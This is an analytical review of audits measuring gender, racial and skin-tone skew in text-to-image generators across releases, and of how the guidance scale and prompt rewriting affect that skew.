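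The labels are a bigger problem because the two classifiers agreed on race for only 55.75% of the images. With labels this uncertain, a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between releases means little. Random labeling mistakes also tend to spread the images over more groups, which makes a model look less skewed than it is.

Racial skew can be large even when the average is flat. *FAIntbench* (2024), a benchmark for bias in image generators, covers seven models, including SDXL. All seven scored best on gender and worst on race when the prompt specified neither.

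### Stereotypes that moved between groups

MAD measures how uneven the groups are but doesn't show which is largest. The table lists the largest group for some of Wu and colleagues' prompts.

| Prompt | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | 46.8% Black | 57.1% Black | 70.5% Asian |
| Illegal person | 89.6% Latino | 62.8% Black | 67.3% Asian |
| Taxi driver | 30.2% White | 31.0% Latino | 68.1% Asian |
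| Housekeeper | 66.0% Asian | 87.0% White | 73.5% Asian |
| Seductive person | 85.7% White | 96.4% White | 77.1% Asian |
| Thug | 98.0% Black | 79.5% Black | 86.0% Black |
| Terrorist | 82.0% Middle Eastern | 66.7% Middle Eastern | 66.7% Middle Eastern |
| Person stealing | 70.5% Black | 38.7% Black | 42.5% Black |

From SD 1.5 to SDXL, the share of images showing Asian people rose from 25.5% to 70.5% for "poor person", from 0% to 67.3% for "illegal person" and from 20.9% to 68.1% for "taxi driver". These changes are far too large to be chance, even with about 50 images per prompt. In every release, at most about 2% of the "poor person" images showed white people.

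The race MAD for "illegal person" fell from 0.222 to 0.147, which counts as an improvement, but the average doesn't capture how the negative label moved from one minority to another. SD 1.5 showed mostly Latino people, SD 2.1 mostly Black people and SDXL mostly Asian people. "Thug" and "terrorist" remained associated with the same groups across the releases and became somewhat less one-sided.

Wu and colleagues also conclude that low-paid jobs shifted towards Asian people in SDXL, citing taxi drivers and housekeepers. The evidence for housekeepers is weak, because SD 1.5 already drew 66% of them as Asian, and with 50 images the rise to 73.5% could be chance. That leaves only taxi drivers to support the conclusion. "Seductive person" also went from mostly White to mostly Asian, so the shift was not limited to poverty and crime.

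Wei and colleagues' test with human raters showed that Asian faces are much easier to label than Latino ones. For "illegal person", the rise in the Asian share is therefore more credible than the finding that nearly 90% of SD 1.5's images showed Latino people.

### The White share in pictures of jobs

Gupta and Brown give the racial mix of their occupation images for four releases:

| Share of images | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL | SD 3 Medium |
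|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 56.7% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 16.1% | 13.3% | 15.2% |

The White share rose with every release, by 5.3 points in total. Gupta and Brown did not test this rise for significance and left a full analysis of race to later work. If all 2,000 images per release were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two releases would be about 3 points, and the rise would be statistically significant. But the images share prompts, and a modest correlation of 0.1 between images from the same prompt would widen the margin to about 5 points, making the result borderline.

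Labelling errors add to the doubt. DeepFace got race wrong in about a quarter of Wei and colleagues' generated images, and Gupta and Brown checked only its gender labels by hand. A change in drawing style could change DeepFace's error rate enough to shift the share of faces labelled White by a few percentage points.

Wu and colleagues found that SDXL drew fewer White people than SD 1.5, whereas the other study found that it drew more. White people were the largest group in all three releases for eight of the ten jobs Wu and colleagues studied. In those eight, the average White share was 75% in SD 1.5, 84% in SD 2.1 and 70% in SDXL.

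Other audits differ by even more. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) reports that more than half of the people in Stable Diffusion's occupational portraits were Asian, about three times the highest share that Gupta and Brown found. A rise of 5 points is hard to interpret when audits disagree this much.

### African homes and ordinary kitchens

Wu and colleagues asked each release for "an African man" and for an African man with his car, his house or his kitchen, generating 50 images per prompt. They looked for signs of poverty, and all three releases depicted the men wearing tattered clothes and living in dilapidated houses.

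They then added "fancy", which contradicts the stereotype, to make the prompt "a photo of an African and his fancy house". SD 1.5 and SD 2.1 still drew poverty. SDXL drew well-dressed men in front of elegant houses with local architectural features. When the prompt named a nationality instead, SDXL succeeded for "Congolese" and "Zimbabwean" but drew stereotyped images for "Ethiopian". Stable Cascade, which Stability AI released in February 2024, again failed to reflect "fancy", so the improvement did not carry over to the company's next model.

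Wu and colleagues judged these pictures by eye and published examples rather than counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The improvement was in prompt consistency, since SDXL responded better to the word "fancy". When the prompt doesn't ask for a fancy house, SDXL still shows an African man's house as a poor one.

Wu and colleagues found another default in pictures of kitchens, front doors and beds. They prompted each release for these with no place named, and then with "in North America", "in Asia" and "in Africa". They used CLIP to convert the pictures to numbers, averaged these for each prompt and compared the averages. In all three releases, the pictures with no place named were most similar to the North American ones and least similar to the African ones.

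### Associations with religion, nationality and sexuality

Krojer and colleagues, who scored existing pictures rather than generated ones, compared two groups at a time using a list of pleasant words ("joy", "trust") and a list of unpleasant ones ("corrupt", "vulgar"). For each picture they calculated a preference for the pleasant words:

ψ(i) = average of σ(i, pleasant word) − average of σ(i, unpleasant word)

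Here σ(i, w) is a matching score, which is higher when the word w helps the denoising network estimate the noise added to picture i. If pleasant words help more than unpleasant ones, ψ is positive. The association score compares the two groups:

d = (average ψ for group X − average ψ for group Y) / standard deviation of ψ over both groups

A score of 1 means the average preference for pleasant words is one standard deviation higher for the first group's pictures than for the second's. A score of 0 means the averages are equal, and a negative score means the second group's average is higher. For two groups of equal size, scores range from about -2 to 2.

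| First group / second group | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Christian / Muslim | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Christian / Jewish | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Hindu / Muslim | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| Jewish / Muslim | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| American / Arab | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Heterosexual / LGBT | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| **Average size, all ten comparisons** | **0.79** | **0.65** |

The average ignores plus and minus signs and includes four more comparisons, all involving Buddhists. Eight of the ten scores moved closer to zero in SD 2.1. Eight of the ten comparisons concern religion, but this doesn't explain the fall, since the scores for the other two, nationality and sexuality, fell too. Both releases still strongly favour Christians over Muslims and heterosexual over LGBT people.

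Krojer and colleagues tested whether each score differs from zero, but not whether the two releases differ from each other. They also warn that this type of score is sometimes unreliable, and that a low score does not prove a model is fair. Religion and sexual orientation are often invisible, so the pictures can represent these groups only roughly. The method also tests how a model responds to existing pictures, not what it generates for users, so a release could score close to zero and still draw every Muslim in the same stereotyped way.

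There are no association scores for SDXL, so the fall from 0.79 to 0.65 covers only the step to SD 2.1, and users' preference for the images did not increase at that step. Krojer and colleagues did run SDXL on their other tests, in which a model matches pictures with descriptions. It did worse than SD 2.1 on almost all of them and worse than SD 1.5 on most. It also gave exact ties between its top choices far more often than SD 2.1. They could not explain this, and it suggests that an association score from SDXL might not be comparable with the earlier ones.

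### Skin tone in 93 groups

Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan (2025) included SDXL in a later audit, *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, and avoided racial labels. They tested 93 socially stigmatized identities, including ethnic minorities, illnesses, disabilities and poverty. They made 50 images per identity with each of SD 1.5, SD 2.1 and SDXL, and more images of a plain "person" for comparison. The prompts asked for a front-facing photo in daylight with a neutral background, to reduce differences in lighting. Unlike Gupta and Brown, they ran SDXL at its native size.

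A program located the skin in each picture and measured its lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Wilson and colleagues call values up to 60 dark. To measure variety, they compared the skin in each picture with the average skin tone for that prompt and averaged the differences. They expressed these differences in ΔE, a measure of how different two colours look to people. People can barely see a ΔE below about 5.

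| Prompts | Lightness: SD 1.5 / SD 2.1 / SDXL | ΔE: SD 1.5 / SD 2.1 / SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Plain "person" | 66.8 / 58.1 / 58.3 | 8.0 / 8.4 / 4.8 |
| All stigmatised identities | 66.6 / 59.5 / 57.4 | 8.2 / 8.4 / 4.6 |
| Ethnicity (7 identities) | 62.2 / 54.8 / 48.9 | 7.2 / 7.9 / 5.0 |
| Religion (4) | 66.6 / 60.5 / 55.5 | 7.6 / 9.5 / 5.1 |
| Sexuality (3) | 68.6 / 65.1 / 61.6 | 7.5 / 7.4 / 4.4 |
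| Working class or poor (1) | 61.2 / 52.9 / 38.1 | 8.6 / 5.2 / 6.6 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that newer releases associate stigma more strongly with dark skin. Their averages give little support for this as a general claim, because images of a plain "person" became darker too. Between SD 1.5 and SDXL, lightness fell by 8.5 points for a plain person and by 9.2 for the stigmatised identities. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that a move away from light skin as the default could, on its own, count as progress.

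The claim that newer releases show stronger skews holds better for particular groups. People described as working class or poor were 6 points darker than a person with no added description in SD 1.5, and 20 points darker in SDXL. For the ethnic groups, the gap grew from about 5 points to 9. Much of that change seems to come from pictures of Black people, whose average lightness fell from 45.9 in SD 2.1 to 32.7 in SDXL. *GLEaN* (2026), which tested only SDXL, also found darker skin for prompts such as "welfare recipient" and "felon", and lighter skin for white-collar jobs.

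The result for poverty is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that SDXL drew most poor people as Asian, because a lightness of 38 is closer to SDXL's average for Black people than to its average for all seven ethnic groups. The two prompts are worded differently, which may have changed who appeared. Dim lighting or dirt on the face could also lower the measured lightness, and Wilson and colleagues note that lighting may vary between identities despite their instructions. The poverty category has only one prompt, so its figures are less certain than those for larger categories.

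The authors also report that SD 2.1 and SDXL draw multiracial people with dark skin, and interpret this as the models assigning them to the more marginalised side of their ancestry. But both releases' images for the plain prompt "person" also fall below the dark-skin threshold of 60, so falling below it is weak evidence of how the models treat multiracial people in particular.

The loss of variety is clearer. The ΔE for a person with no specified identity fell from 8.0 in SD 1.5 to 4.8 in SDXL, and it fell in every category. ΔE was below 5 in 67% of SDXL's images of people with stigmatised identities, compared with 31% of SD 1.5's. The standard deviation of lightness fell from 10.9 to 8.2, below the range of 10.1 to 12.0 found in three collections of real face photographs. More uniform lighting in SDXL's images might explain some of the loss, because the program measures colour and cannot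 distinguish skin tone from lighting.

Wilson and colleagues also cite *OpenBias* (D'Incà et al., 2024) as evidence that SDXL amplifies bias. That study tested SD 1.5, SD 2 and SDXL with a method that searches for biases without a fixed list. Its finding is not specifically about race, so it cannot settle the disagreement over the White share.

"More biased" is therefore too broad a description of SDXL once attributes other than gender are included. It fits certain prompts and the narrower range of skin tones, but not average racial skew. Most of the darkening in skin tone came earlier, with SD 2.1, whose pictures users did not prefer to SD 1.5's. The range of skin tones narrowed with SDXL, whose pictures users strongly preferred, so the narrowing fits the claim that bias increases with fidelity better than any other result for these attributes.

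## Quality rankings and gender skew across developers

If better pictures tend to come with a stronger gender skew, the pattern should also appear among models from other companies. *Beyond the Prompt*, by Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, is the best test of this so far, with quality ratings and gender counts for the same six models. The better-rated models are somewhat more skewed, but with so few models the link could easily be chance, and it disappears with one of the five prompt wordings.

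### Six open models and five hospital jobs

The researchers chose their models from a leaderboard by Artificial Analysis, which converts users' votes into Elo ratings. In September 2025, the leaderboard listed 16 models with downloadable weights. They took five of the top six, leaving out HiDream-I1-fast because it is a faster variant of another model on the list. They added SDXL, which ranked 15th, to represent an earlier generation.

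Each prompt asked for a portrait of a cardiologist, hospital director, nurse, paramedic or surgeon, because a bare prompt such as "a surgeon" often produced a group. The team used each job without an adjective and then with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral". They generated 100 images per combination, 15,000 in all. Every prompt also requested high-quality, ultra-realistic photography, since a few images otherwise looked like drawings.

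The researchers labelled every image by eye, which avoids the classifier errors that weaken Gupta and Brown's results. When a surgical mask hid part of the face, they voted on the label, and the vote was always unanimous. They replaced 68 images that showed no person or both a man and a woman.

The table shows the male percentage for four of the five jobs, averaged over the five wordings. The fifth job, nurse, was 0% male in every model. The last column is the mean distance from 50% male across all five jobs.

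| Model | Elo rating | Cardiologist | Director | Paramedic | Surgeon | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 2.1 (Tencent, 2025) | 1101 | 93 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 45.6 |
| HiDream-I1-dev (HiDream, 2025) | 1079 | 96 | 43 | 93 | 100 | 39.2 |
| Qwen-Image (Alibaba, 2025) | 1068 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 48.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev (Black Forest Labs, 2024) | 1044 | 73 | 17 | 9 | 23 | 34.8 |
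| SD 3.5 Large (Stability AI, 2024) | 1030 | 92 | 85 | 67 | 92 | 37.2 |
| SDXL (Stability AI, 2023) | 838 | 93 | 82 | 63 | 97 | 37.0 |

The published average for HiDream's cardiologists is 96%, but the underlying counts give 94%. Using 94% would lower HiDream's mean distance to 38.8 but would not change the order of the models.

### How well the two rankings agree

Vandewiele and colleagues did not compare skew with the ratings, but their figures are enough to do so. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree:

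r = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The value of r is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite rankings. Qwen-Image, for example, ranks third of the six for quality and first for skew, so its d is 2. The squared differences sum to 12, which gives r = 0.66.

Random rankings of six models would agree at least this well about 9% of the time, so the link may be due to chance even though it looks fairly strong. The correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test. Collecting more images would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from having so few models.

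The correlation also depends on the adjective in the prompt. It is 0.49 with no adjective, 0.60 with "neutral" and 0.66 with "beautiful", but −0.20 with "aesthetic". For "corporate", the published counts for SD 3.5 Large are 94 men and 16 women in 100 images, so one of them must be wrong. The correlation is either 0.49 or 0.66, depending on which count is corrected.

SDXL and SD 3.5 Large come from the same company and have nearly equal skews, at 37.0 and 37.2, even though SD 3.5 Large is rated 192 points higher. With that gap, users should prefer it about 75% of the time. HunyuanImage is rated only 71 points above SD 3.5 Large, so users should prefer it about 60% of the time, yet its skew is 8 points higher. Most of the variation in skew therefore occurs among models of similar quality.

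The three best-rated models all come from Chinese companies and date from 2025, while the other three are older and come from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs. Within each group, the correlation is reversed. Qwen-Image has the lowest rating of the Chinese models and the strongest skew, and FLUX.1-dev has the highest rating of the older models and the weakest skew. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the correlation across all six clearly comes from the gap between the groups. Other differences between the groups, such as training data, text processing or release date, could explain it equally well.

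Each model also ran with its own settings. The guidance scale, for instance, was 1.0 for HiDream and FLUX.1-dev but 8.0 for SDXL.

### FLUX draws more women than men

FLUX.1-dev has the weakest skew of the six models, but only by about 2 points. It is also the only one that drew mostly women. Men make up 24% of its images across the five jobs, compared with 66% to 79% for the other models. It drew 77% of surgeons and 91% of paramedics as women.

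Ranking the models by male share instead of distance from 50% lowers the correlation with quality from 0.66 to 0.26. The share of images that match the stereotype (female nurses, and men in the other four jobs) is 44% for FLUX.1-dev and at least 86% for every other model. FLUX.1-dev is rated much higher than SDXL and is about as far from 50%, but its gender mix is nearly the opposite.

The result differs again when the models are compared with the workforce. Vandewiele and colleagues cite 17% women among surgeons in the United Kingdom. SDXL, with 3% women, is 14 points below that, while FLUX.1-dev is 60 points above it.

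*BAFIS* supports part of this result. With English prompts that named an occupation directly, FLUX.1-dev generated almost equal numbers of men and women, and with paraphrased and group prompts it generated more women than men. But Girrbach and colleagues tested FLUX.1-dev on 575 occupations and found that it generated more men than women, as did the other models they tested. The strong female lean may therefore be specific to prompts for hospital jobs, portraits or high-quality photography.

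Adjectives changed the gender mix as much as the choice of model did. Adding "beautiful" lowered the male share in all six models, including from 75% to 42% in SD 3.5 Large. That model's mean distance from 50% fell by 21 points, from 45 to 24, which is more than the 14-point gap between the most and least skewed models in the table.

The authors also conclude that "corporate" reinforces male depictions, but this effect appears mainly in comparison with "beautiful". Compared with using no adjective, "corporate" clearly raised the male share only in FLUX.1-dev, from 26% to 48%, and lowered it in HiDream and SDXL.

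### Generators built on language models

The three best-rated models in the hospital test all process the prompt with a large language model, while the other three use CLIP or T5 encoders. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested whether using a large language model in this way is associated with stronger skew.

The study compared four generators that use a language model (Qwen-Image, SANA 1.5, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) with four that do not (FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.1-Kontext and two sizes of SD 3.5). The 1,024 prompts had four levels of detail, from "a botanist" to a long description written by a language model. Each generator made ten images per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in them. The bias score measures how far the labels are from equal shares for each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the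 attributes the prompt did not specify.

The generators with language models scored higher on average at every level of detail, and they followed the prompts more closely. Qwen-Image had the highest score, in line with the hospital test. The table gives the scores for six of the models when two other vision-language models did the labelling.

| Generator | Uses a language model | Bias score, GPT-4o | Bias score, InternVL3 |
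|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large | No | 0.748 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.806 | 0.825 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | No | 0.808 | 0.823 |
| SANA 1.5 | Yes | 0.859 | 0.862 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext | No | 0.886 | 0.842 |
| Qwen-Image | Yes | 0.897 | 0.867 |

The two groups overlap when GPT-4o does the labelling, since FLUX.1-Kontext scores above SANA 1.5. The gaps are also smaller with InternVL3. The scores combine four attributes, so they do not show how much of the difference is due to gender.

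All the scores are high partly because the study measured gender with three categories. If the distance is the usual Euclidean one, a generator that drew equal numbers of men and women and nobody in the third category would still score 0.5 on gender.

The result matters for the claim about fidelity because a language model can raise users' ratings by improving prompt consistency. Better-rated models could then be more skewed even if realism did not contribute to the skew. However, models that use a language model are not always rated highly. OmniGen2 uses one but was only 13th on the leaderboard, below FLUX.1-dev and both sizes of SD 3.5.

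Park and colleagues attribute part of the skew to system prompts, which are fixed instructions that developers write to tell the language model how to interpret or expand what the user types. In their tests, removing the system prompt weakened the link between occupations and gender in the encoded text. When they had the language model turn the encoded text back into words, the words often included a gender the user had not mentioned.

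The images changed much less. Without the default system prompt, Qwen-Image's gender score fell only from 0.925 to 0.917, and SANA's rose from 0.906 to 0.916. The system prompt therefore cannot account for much of the gender skew in either model.

New instructions had a larger effect. The team's method, FairPro, has the language model look for likely stereotypes in each prompt and write a system prompt to counter them. Gender scores fell to 0.816 for Qwen-Image and 0.771 for SANA. On GenEval, a test of prompt consistency, both models scored within 0.003 of their original results. Developers could therefore reduce the skew somewhat with little loss of prompt consistency, although both models remained far from balanced.

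### Everyday prompts and real occupations

A model's gender skew on occupation prompts overstates how one-sided its pictures of people are in general. Girrbach and colleagues generated images for 3,217 prompts about activities, places, objects and jobs, and kept 2.29 million that showed a clear gender. Most prompts for a person with an object gave a mix of men and women, most commonly about 40% women, while most occupation prompts gave almost only men.

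Everyday activities could be just as skewed, with women making up, on average, 88% of the people in baby-care scenes and 3% of those mowing lawns. The prompts that produced more women were largely the same across the five models, which came from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs.

For 365 of the occupations, the study also compared the images with the US workforce. It counted a job as amplified if the majority gender had a larger share in the images than in the workforce. The table adds ratings from the September 2025 leaderboard. Both percentage columns are shares of all 365 jobs.

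| Model | Elo rating | Amplified, majority-male jobs | Amplified, majority-female jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1044 | 44.1% | 29.6% | 73.7% |
| SD 3.5 Large | 1030 | 43.6% | 25.8% | 69.3% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 1000 | 45.2% | 31.0% | 76.2% |
| SD 3.5 Medium | 928 | 40.6% | 20.6% | 61.1% |
| SD 3 Medium | Not listed | 41.9% | 20.0% | 61.9% |

Girrbach and colleagues concluded that larger models are not noticeably less biased. On this count, SD 3.5 Large amplified the majority in a share of jobs 8 percentage points higher than SD 3.5 Medium, which has a much lower quality rating. That fits the claim that better models are more skewed. But in Park and colleagues' test of the same two models, the larger one was less biased according to both GPT-4o and InternVL3.

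The two results can both be right because they measure different things. In the amplification count, a 1-point change counts as much as a 40-point change. The count also treats a reversal as an improvement. If 60% of the people in a job are women and a model draws only men, the job counts as "reduced" because the female majority has shrunk.

Comparisons between the FLUX and Stable Diffusion models need extra caution because the team ran FLUX.1-dev at a lower resolution than the other models and added "a high-quality picture of" only to the Stable Diffusion prompts.

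### A hundred models, but no count of men and women

The object test by Vice and colleagues, which found bias falling in general-purpose (or "foundation") models, seems to point the other way. Its score combines three quantities:

bias score = −[ln B + ln(1 − H) + ln(1 − M)]

B measures how evenly the unrequested objects are spread, and is low when a few of them recur often. H measures the mismatch between the objects in the prompt and those in the picture. If the prompt is "an apple on a table" and the picture also contains a knife, two of the three objects match, and H is one third. M is the share of pictures in which a classifier does not recognise the requested object. A lower (more negative) score means less bias.

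| Release | B | H | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.4 | 11.73 | 0.562 | −1.636 |
| SD 2.1 | 11.80 | 0.535 | −1.692 |
| SDXL | 8.65 | 0.508 | −1.449 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 11.58 | 0.494 | −1.768 |

From SD 1.4 to 2.1 to 3.5, only H improves with every release, and H largely measures prompt consistency. The paper states that B improves too, but B is slightly worse for SD 3.5 Large than for either earlier version. What the paper describes as falling bias is mostly a better match between image and prompt.

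SDXL does not fit the trend, scoring as more biased than SD 1.4 because the same unrequested objects recur more often in its pictures. The study classes SDXL as a photo-realism model, so its score does not count against the trend for foundation models.

The photo-realism category contains mostly models that users have tuned for more realistic pictures, so it offers a rough check on fidelity. Its average score is −1.595, almost the same as the −1.596 for foundation models. By this measure, which leaves out gender, tuning for realism did not add bias.

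### Closed services can rewrite the prompt

Many popular image generators run only on their developers' servers, so users cannot see everything that happens between their prompt and the picture. Some services change the prompt before generating the image.

OpenAI's DALL·E 3 revises users' prompts and returns the revised version through its API. In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) sent it the prompt "A Doctor", which it replaced with a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, DALL·E 3 still rewrote it, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

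Prompt rewriting can hide a model's own skew. Suppose a service adds "woman" to 40% of prompts and "man" to another 40%, and its model draws only men when the prompt names no gender. Women would appear in 40% of the images, and an auditor might conclude that the model is nearly balanced.

Hammad and Sowah generated 50 images for each of 30 professions. With DALL·E 3, women were the majority in 28 professions and made up 82% of surgeons and 78% of CEOs. SDXL depicted 98% of surgeons and all CEOs as men. DALL·E 3 was therefore closer to an equal split in both jobs. However, the DALL·E 3 service rewrites prompts, so its figures describe the whole service, and the underlying model could be as skewed as SDXL.

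A service can also use information about the user when it generates images. Emu, Meta's generator, put a Pakistani flag in 86% of its pictures of politicians when the researchers used a Pakistani phone number. With a Ghanaian number, it drew Ghanaian flags.

The output of a closed service can vary between studies too. Hammad and Sowah's averages imply that about 84% of DALL·E 3's nurses were women. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) found 30%, and although it had only ten images of nurses, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. Different prompts, different prompt rewriting or a change to the service could explain it, but outsiders can't go back and check.

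Raza and colleagues tested five image generators on five occupations. Averaged over the jobs, the gender split was 22 percentage points from 50% for DALL·E 3, 31 for FLUX.1-dev and 32 for Google's Imagen 4.0. SDXL-Turbo and xAI's Grok-2 both reached the maximum of 50 because every job came out entirely male or entirely female. With ten images per job, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 12 points by chance, so only the large differences are informative. These show that commercial services vary widely and that a recent one can be as one-sided as SDXL-Turbo.

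*BAFIS* appears to contradict the claim that models with better image quality show more skew. Of its five generators, DALL·E 3 had both the best FID and the lowest gender MAD, at 0.195, compared with 0.381 for SD 3 Medium. If *BAFIS* calculated the MAD separately for each prompt, using four images each, a balanced model would average about 0.19 by chance, so DALL·E 3 may have been nearly balanced.

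However, the FID compared the images with a collection of real faces. A generator that draws a varied mix of people will tend to match such a collection better, so the score partly reflects balance as well as realism. Prompt rewriting could have improved both the balance and the score without making any face look more realistic.

### The small test of GPT-image-1

Gupta and Brown also ran a small test of GPT-image-1, a later OpenAI model, generating 20 images for each of five jobs with a single prompt wording. Men made up 100% of construction workers, 80% of programmers, 70% of firefighters, 65% of cleaners and 35% of nurses. On average, these shares were 26 percentage points away from an even split, compared with 36 to 40 points for the four Stable Diffusion releases in the same jobs.

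The text puts the overall male share at 68.5%, which is impossible with 100 images. The figures for the five jobs average 70%.

The choice of jobs favoured GPT-image-1, because they were described as the five most stereotyped occupations in the Stable Diffusion results. Jobs that one group of models handles worst are likely to look better in almost any other model, just as students with the lowest marks on one test tend to do better on the next. The Stable Diffusion figures also average five wordings, and the images were smaller. GPT-image-1 may well be less skewed, but we can't tell from this test by how much, or whether the model or the surrounding service is responsible.

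### Audits from 2026

Recent audits of newer generators do not settle whether skew rises with quality. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) examines gender and skin tone in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, but it cannot answer this question because it covers only one version from each company.

The widest audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026), covers 27 systems from 2022 to 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. It measured how attractive the generated faces were compared with photographs of real people. Each prompt specified the person's sex, so the study cannot show how often a generator draws women when the prompt leaves sex open.

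Human raters found the faces from each of the 23 generators with enough rated images more attractive than those in real photographs. Two automated measures scored faces from prompts for White people above those from prompts for Black people in every system, including the better-rated commercial services, regardless of their gender mix. This gap was larger than in real photographs, so bias in the measures cannot fully explain it.

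From version 6 to version 8 of Midjourney, the gap between generated and real faces shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations on automated measures, but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale in human ratings. Alvero and colleagues rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces.

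## Guidance scale and sampling steps within a single model

Tests within a single model come closer to isolating the effect of fidelity than comparisons between models do, because the weights stay fixed and the researcher changes only a setting that affects image quality, such as the guidance scale or the number of denoising steps. In these tests, demographic skew usually grows as the guidance scale increases, though not for every prompt, and it can change even when image quality does not.

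### How guidance changes a group's share

In classifier-free guidance, the method behind the guidance scale, the denoising network estimates the noise twice at every step, once with the prompt and once with a blank one. The program then exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

ε̂ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

Here c is the encoded prompt, ∅ is a blank prompt and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the blank-prompt estimates cancel out, leaving only the estimate for c. Above 1, each step moves further from the blank-prompt estimate than it would using the estimate for c alone.

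Guidance can greatly improve image quality. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the example of DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images of ImageNet object classes. Its FID improved from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at a guidance scale of 1.5.

Guidance also changes how often each kind of picture appears. In theory, according to *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026), the probability of an image x becomes

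p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x | c) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^(w − 1)

where p(x | c) is its probability given the prompt, p(x) is its probability with a blank prompt, and ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Images that the prompt makes more likely become more common still.

The effect on a group follows from this. Let s_g be the share of group g for the prompt at scale 1, and b_g its share with a blank prompt, the background. Suppose the prompt changes only how often each group appears and not what its members look like. The ratio in brackets is then s_g / b_g for every image of that group, and adding up the images gives

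share of g at scale w = s_g · (s_g / b_g)^(w − 1) / Σ_h s_h · (s_h / b_h)^(w − 1)

where the sum runs over all groups h.

If a prompt gives 70% men and the background is 50% men, the weights at scale 2 are 0.7 × (0.7/0.5) = 0.98 for men and 0.3 × (0.3/0.5) = 0.18 for women. The share of men is then 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.18), or 84%. At scale 4 it is 97%. The table shows how the result for the same prompt depends on the background.

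| Men with a blank prompt | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 4 | Scale 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 58% | 32% | 7% |

Guidance therefore amplifies a prompt's difference from the background, which does not always amplify the majority. If the background is 80% men, a prompt that gives a smaller majority of men can end up giving mostly women.

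A real prompt also changes what people look like. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general formula for this case. It amounts to raising the bracketed ratio to the power w − 1, averaging the result over each group's images, and multiplying that group's share by the average. If the ratio has the same distribution for men and women, guidance leaves the gender mix unchanged.

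### Why real samplers depart from the formula

The program applies guidance to noisy latents one step at a time, and the resulting samples do not follow the idealised distribution. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved this for simple mixtures of distributions in *What does guidance do?* As the scale rises, the model draws more samples from the outer edge of what the prompt allows. If the network's estimates contain any error, a high enough scale pushes samples beyond that edge, which helps explain why very strong guidance distorts pictures.

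Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) show in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that guidance produces a different distribution with DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, than with DDIM, which can run without it. Neither matches the distribution the guidance formula implies. Two audits of the same release at the same guidance scale could therefore find different gender mixes because they used different samplers.

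Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, give a reason to doubt another of the formula's predictions, that an evenly split prompt stays even if the background is even. They solved a simplified case exactly and found that guidance pulls images towards one typical picture, the one the model would draw if its starting noise were zero. They then tested FLUX-Klein-9B on prompts that gave a near-even split at scale 1, for example between subjects facing left and right. Using the same 512 starting noises at each scale, they found that the version shown in the typical picture became more common as guidance rose. The pull has a limit, and some images still showed the other version at high scales. They did not test gender, but the same effect could skew the gender split for a job that a model draws evenly without guidance.

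In practice, skew at high guidance is milder than the formula suggests. At a scale of 7.5, which Gupta and Brown used, most prompts should give almost entirely one gender, but a fifth of their male shares were close to an even split. (Errors by DeepFace may account for some of these.)

### Small models with a known bias

The effect of guidance is easiest to see when researchers control the training data. Roos and colleagues trained small models on two controlled datasets. In one, nearly all young faces belonged to women and nearly all old faces to men. In the other, the background colour of a handwritten digit usually corresponded to the digit. The same weights could reduce or amplify these biases, depending on the sampling settings. At low guidance and with fewer timesteps, a smaller share of images followed the pattern than in the training data, while at high guidance a larger share did.

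The evidence for amplification is stronger for the digits than for the faces. In the face data for this test, 99.5% of the images already followed the pattern, so the share could rise by at most half a percentage point. One of the digit sets started at 90%.

A version of the experiment with ten digits and ten colours shows that guidance can also make the majority less common. In training, 90% of the nines had a grey background, and grey is close to the average of all the colours. Under strong guidance, the model stopped generating nines on grey. Roos and colleagues explain that guidance pushes images away from the average colour, as the formula would suggest. They switched to two colours to avoid the problem.

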